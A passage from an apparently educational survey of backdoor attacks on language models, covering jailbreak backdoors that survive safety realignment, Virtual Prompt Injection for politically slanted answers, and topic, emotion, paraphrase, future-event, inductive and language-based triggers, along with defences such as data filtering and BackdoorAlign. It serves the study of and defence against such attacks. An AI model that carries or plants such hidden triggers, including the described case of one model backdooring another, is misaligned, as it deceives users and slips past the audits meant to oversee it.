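The refusals are contrast examples that let the model pass a safety audit, and the harmless pairs keep it useful. The training data included only 20 harmful requests, which appeared both with and without the trigger. For the Llama models, the compliant response could be just an opening phrase of agreement, and the trained models then wrote the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed and stopped, as Tan and colleagues also found, so Cao and colleagues trained it on full answers.

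Cao and colleagues used two short triggers, "prices percent figure" and "practice makes perfect", placed after the request. Before realignment, the triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) between 72% and 98% across the three models. The researchers then realigned each model at three strengths, with more passes through the data each time, using 20 refusals, plus 400 harmless conversations for the Llama models. At the middle strength, neither trigger had an ASR above 15% on any model. The lightest realignment was less dependable, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with 91.7% of requests that ended in one of the two triggers.

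It may seem odd that this works, because the realignment data never contain the trigger. The explanation that Cao and colleagues give concerns the feed-forward network, a part of each layer that transforms the vector at each position separately. For an incoming vector *h*, it computes

*a* = *f*(*hW*₁ + *b*₁)

and outputs *aW*₂ + *b*₂, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weight matrices, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are added constants and *f* is a nonlinear function. The vector *a* records how strongly each neuron is active. Cao and colleagues measured *a* at the last token of the input in several middle layers. They did this for the request alone, the trigger alone and the two together, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

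When the trigger was short, the activations for the triggered request closely resembled those for the request alone. For "practice makes perfect", the similarity to the request was between 0.93 and 0.95 in every layer examined, while the similarity to the trigger fell from 0.81 in layer 10 to 0.44 in layer 25. These layers still represent a harmful request with a short trigger mostly as a harmful request, so training the model to refuse the request also tends to affect the triggered version.

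A simplified calculation, which goes a step beyond their paper, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that realignment takes one step on *W*₂ using a request *x* without the trigger. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, and η the size of the step. The step changes *W*₂ by −η*a*(*x*)ᵀ*g*. For the same request with a trigger *t*, the output then changes by

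−η [*a*(*x* + *t*) · *a*(*x*)] *g*.

This is the same correction that *x* receives, scaled by how similar the two activation vectors are. If the vectors have equal length, the triggered request gets 93% of the correction at a cosine similarity of 0.93, and 43% at a similarity of 0.43. Realignment in practice changes many layers, and LoRA changes the details, but the basic reason for the overlap is the same.

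### Making the trigger longer

If this explanation is right, an attacker should want triggered requests to produce activations unlike those of the bare request. Cao and colleagues tried to do this by making the trigger longer than the request. One version used about 30 random common words, and another used lines from *Romeo and Juliet* that describe an apothecary's shop. They put half of the trigger before the request and half after it. In attacks on classifiers, researchers usually keep triggers short to preserve the text's meaning, but here the attacker writes the prompt and only cares about the reply.

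Cao and colleagues also tested Vicuna, an open chat model. The table combines their measurements for the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. The similarities are from layer 25.

| Model and trigger | Similarity to the request alone | Similarity to the trigger alone | ASR before realignment | ASR after the lightest | ASR after the heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, short phrase | 0.93 | 0.44 | 72.3% | 3% | 1.3% |
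| Llama-2, short words | 0.82 | 0.56 | 94.7% | 42% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna, short words | 0.71 | 0.66 | 96.7% | 60% | 40% |
| Llama-2, long random words | 0.53 | 0.73 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 51.3% |
| Vicuna, long sentence | 0.52 | 0.73 | 96.7% | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-2, long sentence | 0.43 | 0.79 | 96.3% | 91% | 25.3% |

After the lightest realignment, the less a backdoor's triggered activations resemble those of the bare request, the more of its ASR remains, and this ordering holds almost perfectly across the backdoors. This supports the explanation better than a contrast between short and long triggers would, because even the two short triggers on Llama-2 fall in the expected order. Vicuna's short trigger, which has intermediate similarity, also keeps an intermediate share of its ASR.

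The pattern fails under the heaviest realignment, where the long sentence on Llama-2 loses most of its ASR despite having the lowest similarity to the request. The calculation above predicts that a long trigger will only slow the damage, because a correction of 43% still adds up over many steps, but it doesn't predict that the random words would survive better. A request wrapped in a long passage also resembles the passage because most of the text is the same. Cao and colleagues never changed the activations while keeping the trigger's length fixed, so similarity may be a by-product of whatever actually protects the backdoor.

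Length isn't the only thing they changed, either. Their short triggers came at the end of the request, while their long ones surrounded it. They also trained the short-trigger backdoors with more harmless examples. A follow-up test on Llama-2 7B separates length from position. It gives the average ASR for five kinds of trigger text after light realignment:

| Length of trigger | Before the request | After the request | Split around it |
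|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 tokens | 29.7% | 40% | 78.3% |
| 40 to 50 tokens | 33.7% | 62.3% | 93.0% |
| 60 to 70 tokens | 65.3% | 76% | 93.7% |

Longer triggers do better in every position, but position matters about as much as length. A trigger of 20 to 30 tokens split around the request did better than one of 60 to 70 tokens placed before or after it. After five passes of realignment, the best triggers made of coherent sentences held up better than the best made of random words.

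### What a model detects in a long passage

Cao and colleagues also tested how much of the Shakespearean passage is needed to trigger the backdoor in Llama-2 7B. When they deleted words at random, ASR fell from 96.3% with the whole passage to 86.7% with a quarter of the words missing, 63.3% with half missing and 8.3% with three quarters missing. They also split the passage into six fragments and tested each on its own. No fragment had an ASR above 6.7%.

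So the model responds to how much of the passage is present, not to one key word or an exact string. Even this trigger, which the attacker wrote as one fixed text, becomes a class of patterns once the model has learned it. A defender who deletes a few random words from each prompt would barely weaken it.

The backdoored models mostly passed the safety tests too. Without the trigger, the two Llama-2 models and GPT-3.5 Turbo with long-trigger backdoors each refused at least 99% of the 300 harmful requests, but those requests came from the same collection as the training requests. On 50 requests from another collection, the Llama models with long triggers refused between 82% and 92%, compared with 98% before the attack. Alignment drift may explain some of the drop. Whatever the cause, an auditor using requests from a different collection could have noticed the change.

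A defender can realign the models for longer, but this makes them worse at following instructions. After the heaviest realignment, their scores on MT-Bench, which tests this ability in chat models, were 9% to 25% below those of the original models. The backdoor training itself caused part of that loss. Llama-2 13B, for instance, fell from 6.65 to 6.05 when Cao and colleagues inserted the backdoor, and then to 4.98 after the heaviest realignment.

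### The long trigger on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the attack on five smaller and newer models, using 60 to 70 tokens of Shakespearean text. They then realigned each model on 50 refusals and tested it on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | ASR before realignment | ASR after | False activations before | False activations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 84% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| Llama 3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
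| Llama 3B Instruct | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3B Instruct and Qwen 4B fit the original claim. Their backdoors remained after this round of realignment, and they still refused every request without the trigger. Li and colleagues say that realignment increased the ASR of these two models, but the increases were three and four requests out of 50, too few to conclude that realignment strengthens a backdoor.

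Qwen 4B Instruct gave the opposite result, with ASR falling from 56% to 6% (28 requests to 3). Its backdoor was weaker to begin with, but the drop is far too large to be noise. The Llama 1B result is little evidence for or against persistence. The model complied with 78% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger added hardly any compliance that realignment could remove.

Llama 3B gave the strangest result. After training on 50 refusals, it did not refuse a single test request, with or without the trigger. The backdoor was gone, since the trigger no longer made any difference, but the model had become worse. As in the BadAgent replication, ASR alone would hide this. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's refusal behaviour collapsed, but they scored replies by searching for refusal phrases, so a model that had started to write nonsense would also score 100%.

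The replication also differs from the original in ways that could make the trigger either easier or harder to remove. Li and colleagues describe the test trigger as a prefix, and in the earlier experiments a trigger placed only before the request was much easier to remove. But they also report realigning with refusals alone, whereas Cao and colleagues had found that adding harmless conversations made the realignment of Llama models more effective.

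Li and colleagues didn't train short-trigger backdoors for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether trigger length made a difference. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a long trigger with a conventional backdoor. On Llama 3.1 8B, realignment cut the conventional backdoor's success rate from 95.2% to 0.0% and the long trigger's from 97.1% to 14.4%. On Qwen 3.5 9B, it cut the conventional backdoor's success rate from 99.0% to 1.4%, but the long trigger's only from 98.6% to 97.1%.

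The comparative part of the original claim therefore holds up fairly well. In each of these direct comparisons where both backdoors initially worked, the long trigger kept more of its ASR than the short or conventional one. The broader claim that long triggers generally survive realignment does not hold, since it fails on Qwen 4B Instruct and largely fails on Llama 3.1 8B. The model family does not predict the outcome either, because Llama resisted realignment among the small instruction-tuned models and Qwen resisted it among the larger ones. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although they wrongly say the original claim rests on one model; Cao and colleagues had tested four. None of these studies measured activations in the models where the long trigger failed, which would be the obvious next test of the explanation.

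### A secret prefix as a safeguard

A company that offers fine-tuning can use a long trigger to protect its own model. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) introduces BackdoorAlign, a defence for services where customers upload training data. The company generates a secret prefix of 150 random tokens, which serves as the trigger, and puts it in front of a few harmful requests paired with safe answers, which serve as the payload. It mixes these examples into the customer's data before fine-tuning, then adds the prefix to every prompt when the model is in use.

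With only 11 such examples, the defence restored safety to nearly its original level and barely affected performance on the customer's task. Mixing in ordinary safety examples usually takes many more. The calculation about activations suggests one reason the prefix might help. Harmful examples in the customer's data don't contain it, so if 150 random tokens dominate the activations, whatever the model learns from those examples should carry over only weakly to prompts that begin with the prefix. This is an inference from the attack experiments, and a model trained with this defence might have different activations.

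The company must keep the prefix secret, since a customer who knew it could pair it with harmful answers in the uploaded data. A prefix of random tokens is practically impossible to guess, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁶⁷⁶ possible prefixes. The company must also control every prompt that reaches the model. If it releases the weights, anyone can leave out the prefix and use a model whose safety training the customer's data may have destroyed.

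Li and colleagues tested BackdoorAlign against the weight-editing attack BadEdit, which BackdoorAlign was not designed to stop. It reduced the ASR in the settings where the attack had worked best, in one case from 40% to 0%. But adding the prefix at test time changed the ASR by less than four percentage points, so most of the protection there must have come from the extra training. That isn't surprising, because the BadEdit payload in these tests was a wrong label for a harmless text, and there is no obvious reason why a prefix that makes a model refuse harmful requests would correct it.

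Li, Zhao and colleagues see BackdoorAlign as the closest precedent for a wider set of useful backdoors. In their benchmark, triggers switch on a safety mode, a writing style, a statement of who made the model, or access to restricted answers. Their ideal model gives the special behaviour *U*(*x*) whenever the trigger is present and its normal output *f*(*x*) otherwise. A trained model only approximates this rule, which matters for access control. If a model learned a long password the way Llama-2 learned its Shakespearean passage, a password with a quarter of its words missing would usually still work. Contrast examples with slightly wrong passwords would probably help, but it seems safer to check the password with ordinary software, which can compare two strings exactly.

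## Triggers made of topics, styles and facts about the world

A backdoor's trigger can be a topic, even if the prompts about it have no words in common. For example, a model might give odd answers only to questions about baking, such as why a loaf collapsed or how warm to keep dough overnight.

A search can find a trigger word in an input, but deciding whether an input matches a trigger topic takes judgement. If the topic is baking, people could disagree about whether a question about the price of wheat counts. ASR and the false activation rate both depend on which test inputs count as triggered, so both are less exact when the trigger is a topic or a style.

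### Virtual Prompt Injection

The best-known attack of this kind comes from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario, which is a set of instructions described in words, such as "discussing Joe Biden". The attacker also chooses a virtual prompt, which is an extra instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model *M* should behave as if users had typed the virtual prompt themselves, but only within the scenario. If *p* is the virtual prompt and ⊕ joins two texts, then

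*M*(*x*) = the response to *x* ⊕ *p*, if *x* fits the trigger scenario,

*M*(*x*) = the response to *x*, otherwise.

The trigger scenario is the condition under which the backdoor is meant to activate, and the payload is whatever difference the virtual prompt makes to an answer. This lets an attacker specify a payload that takes a different form in every reply.

To make the poisoned examples, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied instructions that fit the scenario. A more capable "teacher" model then answered each instruction with the virtual prompt attached. They removed the virtual prompt and paired the original instruction with the teacher's answer. The data therefore contain questions about a politician and slanted answers, but no description of the scenario or request for a slant, so the model has to learn both the scenario and the slant from the examples.

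Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca, an early open model fine-tuned from Llama on 52,000 instructions. They replaced 1% of those instructions (520) with poisoned ones. To measure sentiment, they had ChatGPT classify the model's answers to 200 new instructions on each topic. They also tested a harmless payload, a line of code that prints a silly word, with "generating Python code" as the scenario. The table shows how often each payload appeared in Alpaca's answers. The last column shows how much quality the backdoored model lost on triggered instructions, based on GPT-4's ratings on a ten-point scale.

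| Payload | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, virtual prompt typed in | Backdoored model | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 2.0 |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 2.6 |
| Negative about abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93% | 0.7 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 82% | 93% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73% | 0.7 |
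| Extra line of Python | 0% | 6.1% | 39.6% | not rated |

The backdoor worked better than typing the virtual prompt openly, in every row. This makes sense because Alpaca often failed to follow the typed instruction, while the poisoned answers came from a teacher model that followed it well. When the teacher received the same instruction, 44% of its answers about Biden were negative, almost exactly the backdoored model's rate.

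The high scores in the positive rows are only partly due to the backdoor. The backdoored model praised Biden in 93% of its answers, but the ordinary model already did so in 82.5%.

In one control experiment, training on the same instructions with normal answers hardly changed the sentiment, so extra examples about a topic don't slant a model by themselves. In another, Yan and colleagues trained on poisoned answers about random subjects, each written with the virtual prompt attached. Only 10.5% of the model's answers about Biden were then negative, far below the attack's 44.5%, so the payload has to come with the topic in training.

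Even a few poisoned examples had some effect. With 26 examples, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 the figure was 40%. Going from 52 to 520 added less than five percentage points. Yan and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining test instructions leave no room for a slant, such as a question about which president Biden served under. If so, the figure could not have reached 100%. The code payload was harder to install and only started to appear at about 260 examples, perhaps because the extra line could go anywhere in a program and was unrelated to the task.

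The code payload also stayed mostly within its scenario. On questions about Java, another programming language, 3% of the answers contained the extra line.

Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" would be a stricter name for their attack than "backdoor", because the trigger is part of what the user is asking about. But a topic trigger still meets the definition of a backdoor as a conditional behaviour. Yan and colleagues also point out that the attacker could be the company that develops the model. A company that wanted to slant its model's answers could put an instruction in a hidden system prompt, but users sometimes extract those prompts, and a backdoored model would have no such text to extract.

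### Filtering the training data

The poisoned answers respond to an instruction that is no longer there, so they fit the remaining instruction slightly badly. Yan and colleagues used this mismatch to find them, by having ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and removing those below a threshold. For the code payload and for negative answers about Biden and OpenAI, the filtering brought the payload down to about the level the virtual prompt has on a clean model. The filtering also worked for positive answers about OpenAI.

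The filter did less well on both abortion payloads and on praise for Biden. In those cases, the backdoored model's answers had lost one point of quality or less, compared with two or more for the negative answers about Biden and OpenAI. This suggests that the filter catches poison only when the poison makes answers worse. An attacker with a subtler payload or a better teacher would probably get more poisoned examples past the filter.

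Yan and colleagues also tried adding to each prompt a request for accurate, unbiased answers, without changing the model. This had almost no effect on the sentiment of Alpaca's answers. It reduced a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%.

### A mixed replication

Li and colleagues repeated both kinds of attack at the same 1% poisoning rate on three newer models, with opposite results. The code attack, the Python experiment described earlier, worked better than in the original. The extra line appeared in about two thirds of the answers about Python, compared with 39.6% for Alpaca. One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues trained on requests to write code but tested on half-written programs to complete, a mismatch they suspected had lowered their rate.

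The sentiment attack failed because it moved the models' opinions in the wrong direction, although a test that recorded any change in sentiment would have counted it as a success. The replication is therefore good evidence that newer models can learn a topic as a trigger, but it provides no evidence that an attacker can use this method to steer their opinions on that topic.

### A topic or just a name?

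Most instructions about Joe Biden contain the word "Biden". A model that had learned to react only to that word would pass all the sentiment tests above, and contrast prompts about other politicians wouldn't expose this. The experiments would then show an ordinary word trigger that uses an unusually common word.

Better evidence comes from small test backdoors that Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, trained into Llama 3.1 8B. They took ordinary chat prompts and had another model rephrase them so that they involved a concept such as fruit, with instructions to avoid obvious words such as "fruit" itself. Each rephrased prompt came with a fixed silly reply. They then tested each model on 100 new triggered prompts and 100 ordinary ones:

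| Intended condition | Payload on triggered prompts | Payload on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Relates to fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Relates to fruit and to snow sports | 96% | 1% |
| Mentions astrology in prophetic-sounding language | 91% | 0% |

These models can't have depended on one word, though they may have used a long list of related words, such as "orchard" and "ripe". The second and third rows describe two-part conditions, like the composite word triggers discussed earlier, but each part is a concept or a style. The 100 ordinary prompts don't show whether fruit alone would be enough.

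Another of their models learned the wrong condition. Its intended trigger was a complaint about working from home with slow wifi. One of the researchers, who did not know the intended trigger, found that complaints about a stressful job in finance activated the payload. The model seems to have learned a broader trigger, such as complaints about work.

### Style and emotion

A style trigger depends on how a text is written, whatever its subject. Fanchao Qi and colleagues introduced style triggers for text classifiers in *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021). They used a language model to rewrite training examples in a chosen style, a method that can add the trigger to any text without changing its meaning.

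In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use emotional tone as the trigger. They describe emotions by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or agitated). Anger is unpleasant and agitated, while humility, in their scheme, is pleasant and calm. They had a language model rewrite a small share of the training instructions in the chosen tone, and used a second model to compare each rewrite's meaning with the original so they could prefer the most faithful versions. "Suggest a name for my café" might become "I need a name for my café, and I need it NOW!" The payload was a fixed, irrelevant sentence, or a chosen label in the classification tasks.

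At a poisoning rate of 1% (364 instructions in one dataset and 55 in another), the attack success rate was at least 98.25% on all four main models. None of the models produced the payload on 500 neutral prompts.

Angry writing also has obvious surface features, so Liu and colleagues tested whether these were the real trigger. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Test prompt | Payload appears |
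|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% |
| Neutral, with capital letters added | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation added | 5.8% |
| Neutral, with emoji added | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three added | 45.3% |
| Emotional, with all three normalised or removed | 93.1% |
| Emotional | 98.4% |

The models clearly use more than punctuation and emoji, since the payload nearly always appears even without them. But these features can also activate the backdoor on their own, although Liu and colleagues conclude that they cannot. In their own tests, a calm question with a few emoji produced the payload almost a third of the time, and more than half of the time on Qwen2.5, so the activation set includes many prompts that aren't emotional.

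In a further test, Liu and colleagues rewrote emotional prompts to remove the emotion while keeping the meaning. The payload rate fell from 93–99% to zero. A language model had rewritten both versions, so the trigger wasn't a trace of the rewriting. But the test doesn't show whether the trigger was the emotion or its vocabulary, because calming a prompt also removes the swear words and the "NOW". Angry prompts without any of the angry words used in training would be a stricter test.

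A filter that looks for out-of-place words was ineffective against the emotional trigger. On one Llama 2 model, it reduced the ASR of a composite word trigger from 90% to 12% but left the emotional trigger's at 99%. Further fine-tuning on clean data also had little effect, lowering the emotional trigger's ASR to 94% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

This persistence fits Cao and colleagues' explanation for long triggers, which is that later training removes a backdoor to the extent that triggered and untriggered prompts produce similar activations. In the last layer, Liu and colleagues report average cosine similarities of only 0.08 and 0.12 between neutral prompts and two kinds of emotional rewrite. The two groups measured different layers in different ways, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

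Liu and colleagues also report that their emotion trigger outlasted Virtual Prompt Injection, whose ASR fell to about 60% after clean fine-tuning. But their version of that attack used the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction as its trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how well topic triggers survive clean fine-tuning.

An emotional trigger is hard for an attacker to keep hidden, because users often get annoyed at chatbots. The model's owner would see the payload as soon as that happened.

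### Paraphrases that change with every prompt

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *AdvBDGen*, found that when they poisoned between 1% and 5% of a fine-tuning dataset, a fixed sentence worked as a trigger but an informal style was unreliable. The dataset was for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. To test the style trigger, they rewrote prompts informally and swapped the marks, so that the model learned to prefer the harmful answer.

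The tasks differ a lot, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-perfect results for emotion. Liu and colleagues taught their models one fixed reply, while Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a different harmful answer to every prompt and could only swap existing answers, not write new ones. Informality is also a weaker signal than rage. If many of the clean prompts are informal too, they train the model to answer informal prompts normally, which works against the attacker.

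They trained a language model to invent better triggers. This generator rewrites each prompt, and two detector models, one strong and one weak, classify prompts as original or rewritten. The generator gets a higher score for keeping the prompt's meaning and for rewrites that the strong detector recognises, and a lower score for rewrites that the weak detector recognises. If the strong detector can learn the pattern, the victim model probably can too. Without the weak detector, the generator added the same string to every prompt, because that was the easiest way to make its rewrites recognisable to the strong detector.

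The finished triggers are paraphrases that differ for each prompt. They were about as effective as a fixed sentence, and they also worked on models from other families that were not used to train the generator. When Pathmanathan and colleagues generated 100 versions of each test prompt, 40% to 60% of the paraphrases activated the payload, compared with 10% to 20% for the plain informal rewrites.

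A defender who searches the training data for repeated phrases can find a fixed sentence but not these paraphrases. Pathmanathan and colleagues considered a defender who had found as many as 1,000 of the triggers and trained the model to behave normally on each. The paraphrase backdoor survived this training much better than the fixed-sentence backdoor did. A defence that alters the model's internal activations during training worked against both.

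The trigger in this attack is whatever the strong detector learned to recognise, which is hard to put into words. An attacker who uses a topic or an emotion as the trigger can at least name it, but this attacker may not be able to describe the trigger any better than the defender can.

### Do meanings make better triggers than words?

Researchers often divide triggers into syntactic ones, which consist of particular tokens, and semantic ones, which depend on meaning. ("Syntactic" is a confusing name, because a trigger based on sentence structure is syntactic in the ordinary sense but needs no particular tokens.) *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compares the two in over 1,000 evaluations. The attacker in the study is the model's own developer, who can poison any share of the data, up to all of it.

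Das and colleagues used the three sentiment topics from Yan and colleagues and had another model score the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. Llama-2 7B scored 0.13 before any attack. Semantic triggers were more effective on average at making answers more negative. They suggest this is because such triggers change the model more broadly than a reaction to a few tokens does.

It is unclear how much of the advantage that Das and colleagues found for semantic triggers comes from the triggers and how much from better-written poisoned answers. Virtual Prompt Injection had the highest average and was the only attack whose poisoned answers came from GPT-4, which Das and colleagues themselves credit for the result. It averaged 0.37 when each poisoned answer was only the slanted one, and 0.48 when a normal answer came first. All the other attacks used answers from Llama-2 itself. Among those,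 with slanted answers alone, plain supervised fine-tuning with a topic trigger averaged 0.21, the same as the composite word trigger and slightly below the other syntactic attack, at 0.22. Only DPO with a topic trigger did better, at 0.29.

The average for plain fine-tuning also combines very different results. Scores average about 0.14 at poisoning rates from 5% to 50%, so the attack did almost nothing, and rise to 0.42 only when every training example is poisoned. The model then has no normal examples from which to learn to limit its negativity to the trigger topic, so it may have become more negative about everything. Das and colleagues measure sentiment on triggered prompts and general knowledge on a standard exam, but neither test would detect this. Without a false activation rate, the result at 100% is weak evidence of a backdoor.

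No attack made the answers much more positive. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, down from a starting value of 0.13. Alpaca also praised most topics before it was poisoned, so in both studies the attacks had little room to make answers more positive. The small effect therefore reflects how positive the models already were more than how well the triggers work.

### Conditions that depend on what a model knows

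A model can recognise triggers such as fruit or anger from the prompt alone, but other triggers also require knowledge about the world. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a payload on news headlines from after the end of their training data and to behave normally on older headlines. The wording of a headline doesn't mark it as new, so the model has to recognise that it doesn't know the event.

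Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations separated past from future events with about 90% accuracy, so models do represent this difference. A backdoor triggered by future events could be useful to an attacker because developers test a model before most of those events have happened.

Standard safety training removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors with a simple trigger phrase, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Triggers based on meaning are therefore not always more persistent than trigger words, despite the results for emotion and paraphrases.

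In all of these attacks, the training data contain examples of the trigger with the payload. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and colleagues (2025), describes backdoors that don't need such examples. The paper starts from the observation that a model fine-tuned on outdated names for bird species behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The model had learned from the bird names that it was writing in a certain period, and it drew the rest of this behavior from its earlier knowledge of that period.

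Betley and colleagues used the same effect to make a backdoor based on the *Terminator* films. In the first film, set in 1984, a robot comes to kill the heroine. In the second, a robot of the same type protects her son. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the good robot's goals, using only examples from the sequels, whose years run from 1995 to 2020. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the bad robot's goals. Neither the trigger nor the payload was in the training data. The model connected them through what it had learned about the films before fine-tuning.

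A second experiment, reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, tested whether a model could work out a code. Each trigger was a string of digits that contained a US president's place in the sequence of presidents, such as 016 for Lincoln. The answers in training gave non-political facts that matched that president. The data left out some presidents, including Obama and Trump. When given a string for one of them, the model could still identify the president and take on his political positions, though it had seen neither that string nor any political answers in training.

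When the trigger is the year 1984, the sum over triggered examples in the loss function given earlier is empty. Nothing in the training objective rewards the payload, so the backdoor comes entirely from how the model generalizes to new inputs. Counting poisoned examples or calculating a poisoning rate makes little sense, because no single example is poisoned in the usual way.

Data filtering has the same problem, because someone who read every training example would find only a helpful robot and would have to guess what it implies about 1984. Betley and colleagues show a related problem with a dataset of 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identifies him, so a filter that checks one example at a time has nothing to remove, but a model trained on all of them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

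The method restricts the attacker to connections that the model already knows. A famous story about 1984 has a good and a bad version of the same character, but there may be no such story for the trigger and payload that an attacker wants.

### Which triggers matter for alignment

Qin and colleagues argue that people who worry about misaligned AI should care more about semantic triggers, which are conditions with a meaning, than about arbitrary strings. They are concerned that a model might behave badly in rare circumstances without anyone having planned it. For example, it might write insecure code once it detects that it is in real use, or favour job applicants of one nationality. A model is unlikely to develop a hidden reaction to "abc123" by accident, so researchers may learn little about unplanned bad behaviour from experiments with such strings. Qin and colleagues add that semantic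 triggers may be easier to uncover, since the model has to compute something like "this is real use" before it acts, and researchers can look for that computation.

The argument works for accidental misalignment but is weaker for sabotage, because an attacker can choose any trigger and will often prefer one that nobody activates by chance. In a comment on the post, Jan Betley described a case that combines the two, where a misaligned model helps to train another model and plants an arbitrary trigger in it. He called it far-fetched, and Qin agreed there was some possibility of it.

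Betley also questioned the distinction itself, using the example of a command to install version 2.12.0 of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. The command is a fixed string that a filter could search for. But that version did not exist when he wrote, in August 2025, so a model could also infer from the command that it was running at a later date. The command could therefore act as a trigger through either its exact wording or what it implies about the date.

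Qin would call the trigger semantic if version 2.13, or a new version of some other library, also activated the payload, because the model would then be reacting to the date. If only the exact string works, the trigger is just a string. The poisoned examples might contain the same command in both cases, so someone has to test the trained model on neighbouring inputs to tell which kind of trigger it learned.

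## Language as a trigger, and triggers that work across languages

Language can play several parts in a backdoor, and people often run them together. A model may show the payload whenever the user writes in a certain language, or only when one prompt mixes several languages in a set order. In both cases, language is the trigger. A separate possibility is that the trigger is an ordinary phrase or topic, and a backdoor that the attacker teaches in one language also works in others. (Language can also be the payload, when a trigger makes a model switch its output language.)

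### The user's language

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the language of the prompt as the trigger. The attacker publishes a finished model and so controls all of its training. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker takes 5% of the training examples for a task, translates them into the trigger language and replaces the answers with the payload. Payloads included an insulting sentence about speakers of that language and a fixed wrong answer to multiple-choice questions.

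Models easily learn to treat a prompt's language as a trigger, probably because nearly every token in a German prompt, for example, marks it as German. Wang and colleagues tested seven trigger languages on two text classifiers, one built on mBERT, an older multilingual model, and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 96% and 99.9%, and accuracy on English text fell by about one percentage point at most. They also tested question answering on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. ASR was above 85% in most settings, but the lowest was 25.5%.

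Models sometimes learned a much narrower condition than "the prompt is in French". After training on French questions from one commonsense quiz, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned a condition closer to "the prompt is in French and similar to this quiz". Its ASR was 97% on new questions from that quiz, 63% on French maths problems, and 6% on French questions about everyday physical tasks.

An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask needs a backdoor that activates on a wider range of prompts. The full BadLingual method therefore trains on general chat sentences. It then searches for opening words that stop the payload from appearing, and trains the model to produce the payload despite them. This is the opposite of using contrast examples, because it teaches the model what to ignore.

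The extra openings raised ASR modestly on average, from 37.6% to 49.6% across three chat models, three trigger languages and six tasks. ASR was highest for a DeepSeek model with French, at 88.6%, and lowest for a Qwen model with German, at 16.0%. The openings weakened the attack in two of the nine combinations of model and language. Wang and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often replied in Chinese regardless of the user's language, and suspect that Chinese text dominated its instruction training.

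The model may also learn too broad a trigger condition. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that targets German speakers while French and Chinese speakers get normal answers, but their main tests of normal behaviour use English. If all the clean training examples are in English, "in German" and "not in English" fit the data equally well, so a Dutch speaker might get the payload too. Clean Dutch examples would be a natural way to teach the model the difference, and measuring the false activation rate in each language would show whether it needed them.

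### Who is exposed

A language trigger affects everyone who writes to the model in that language, including students and second-language speakers, but misses members of the targeted community who write in English. Wang and colleagues think attackers have little reason to choose English, because more than a billion people speak it as a second language and the attack would affect too many people outside the intended target. A language that few outsiders speak lets an attacker target a community more precisely. Developers are also less likely to test the model thoroughly in such a language, and some of its speakers have no other language to switch to.

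A topic trigger can select its victims, as a language trigger can, so Wang and colleagues go too far in claiming that earlier triggers cannot. For example, a backdoor triggered by questions about one country's tax forms mostly affects people who pay tax there. A language trigger differs in that it covers everything a person asks in that language.

How long the attack lasts would depend on the payload. If a model insulted German speakers in every reply, they would complain and the backdoor would soon be public. Wrong or careless answers would be harder to notice, because many models are already worse in some languages and users might blame the errors on that. Wang and colleagues list this as a possible aim, but they tested wrong answers only in the simpler attack, where the attacker knows the task in advance.

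### Several languages in a fixed order

In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a sequence of languages as the trigger, such as Chinese, then English, then German. They split a text into segments, translate each segment into the language assigned to its position, and change the answer to the payload. They poisoned 5% of 4,000 training examples. In their two multilingual datasets, a third of the clean examples were entirely in Chinese, a third in English and a third in German. No single language predicts the payload in these datasets, so the model has to detect the combination.

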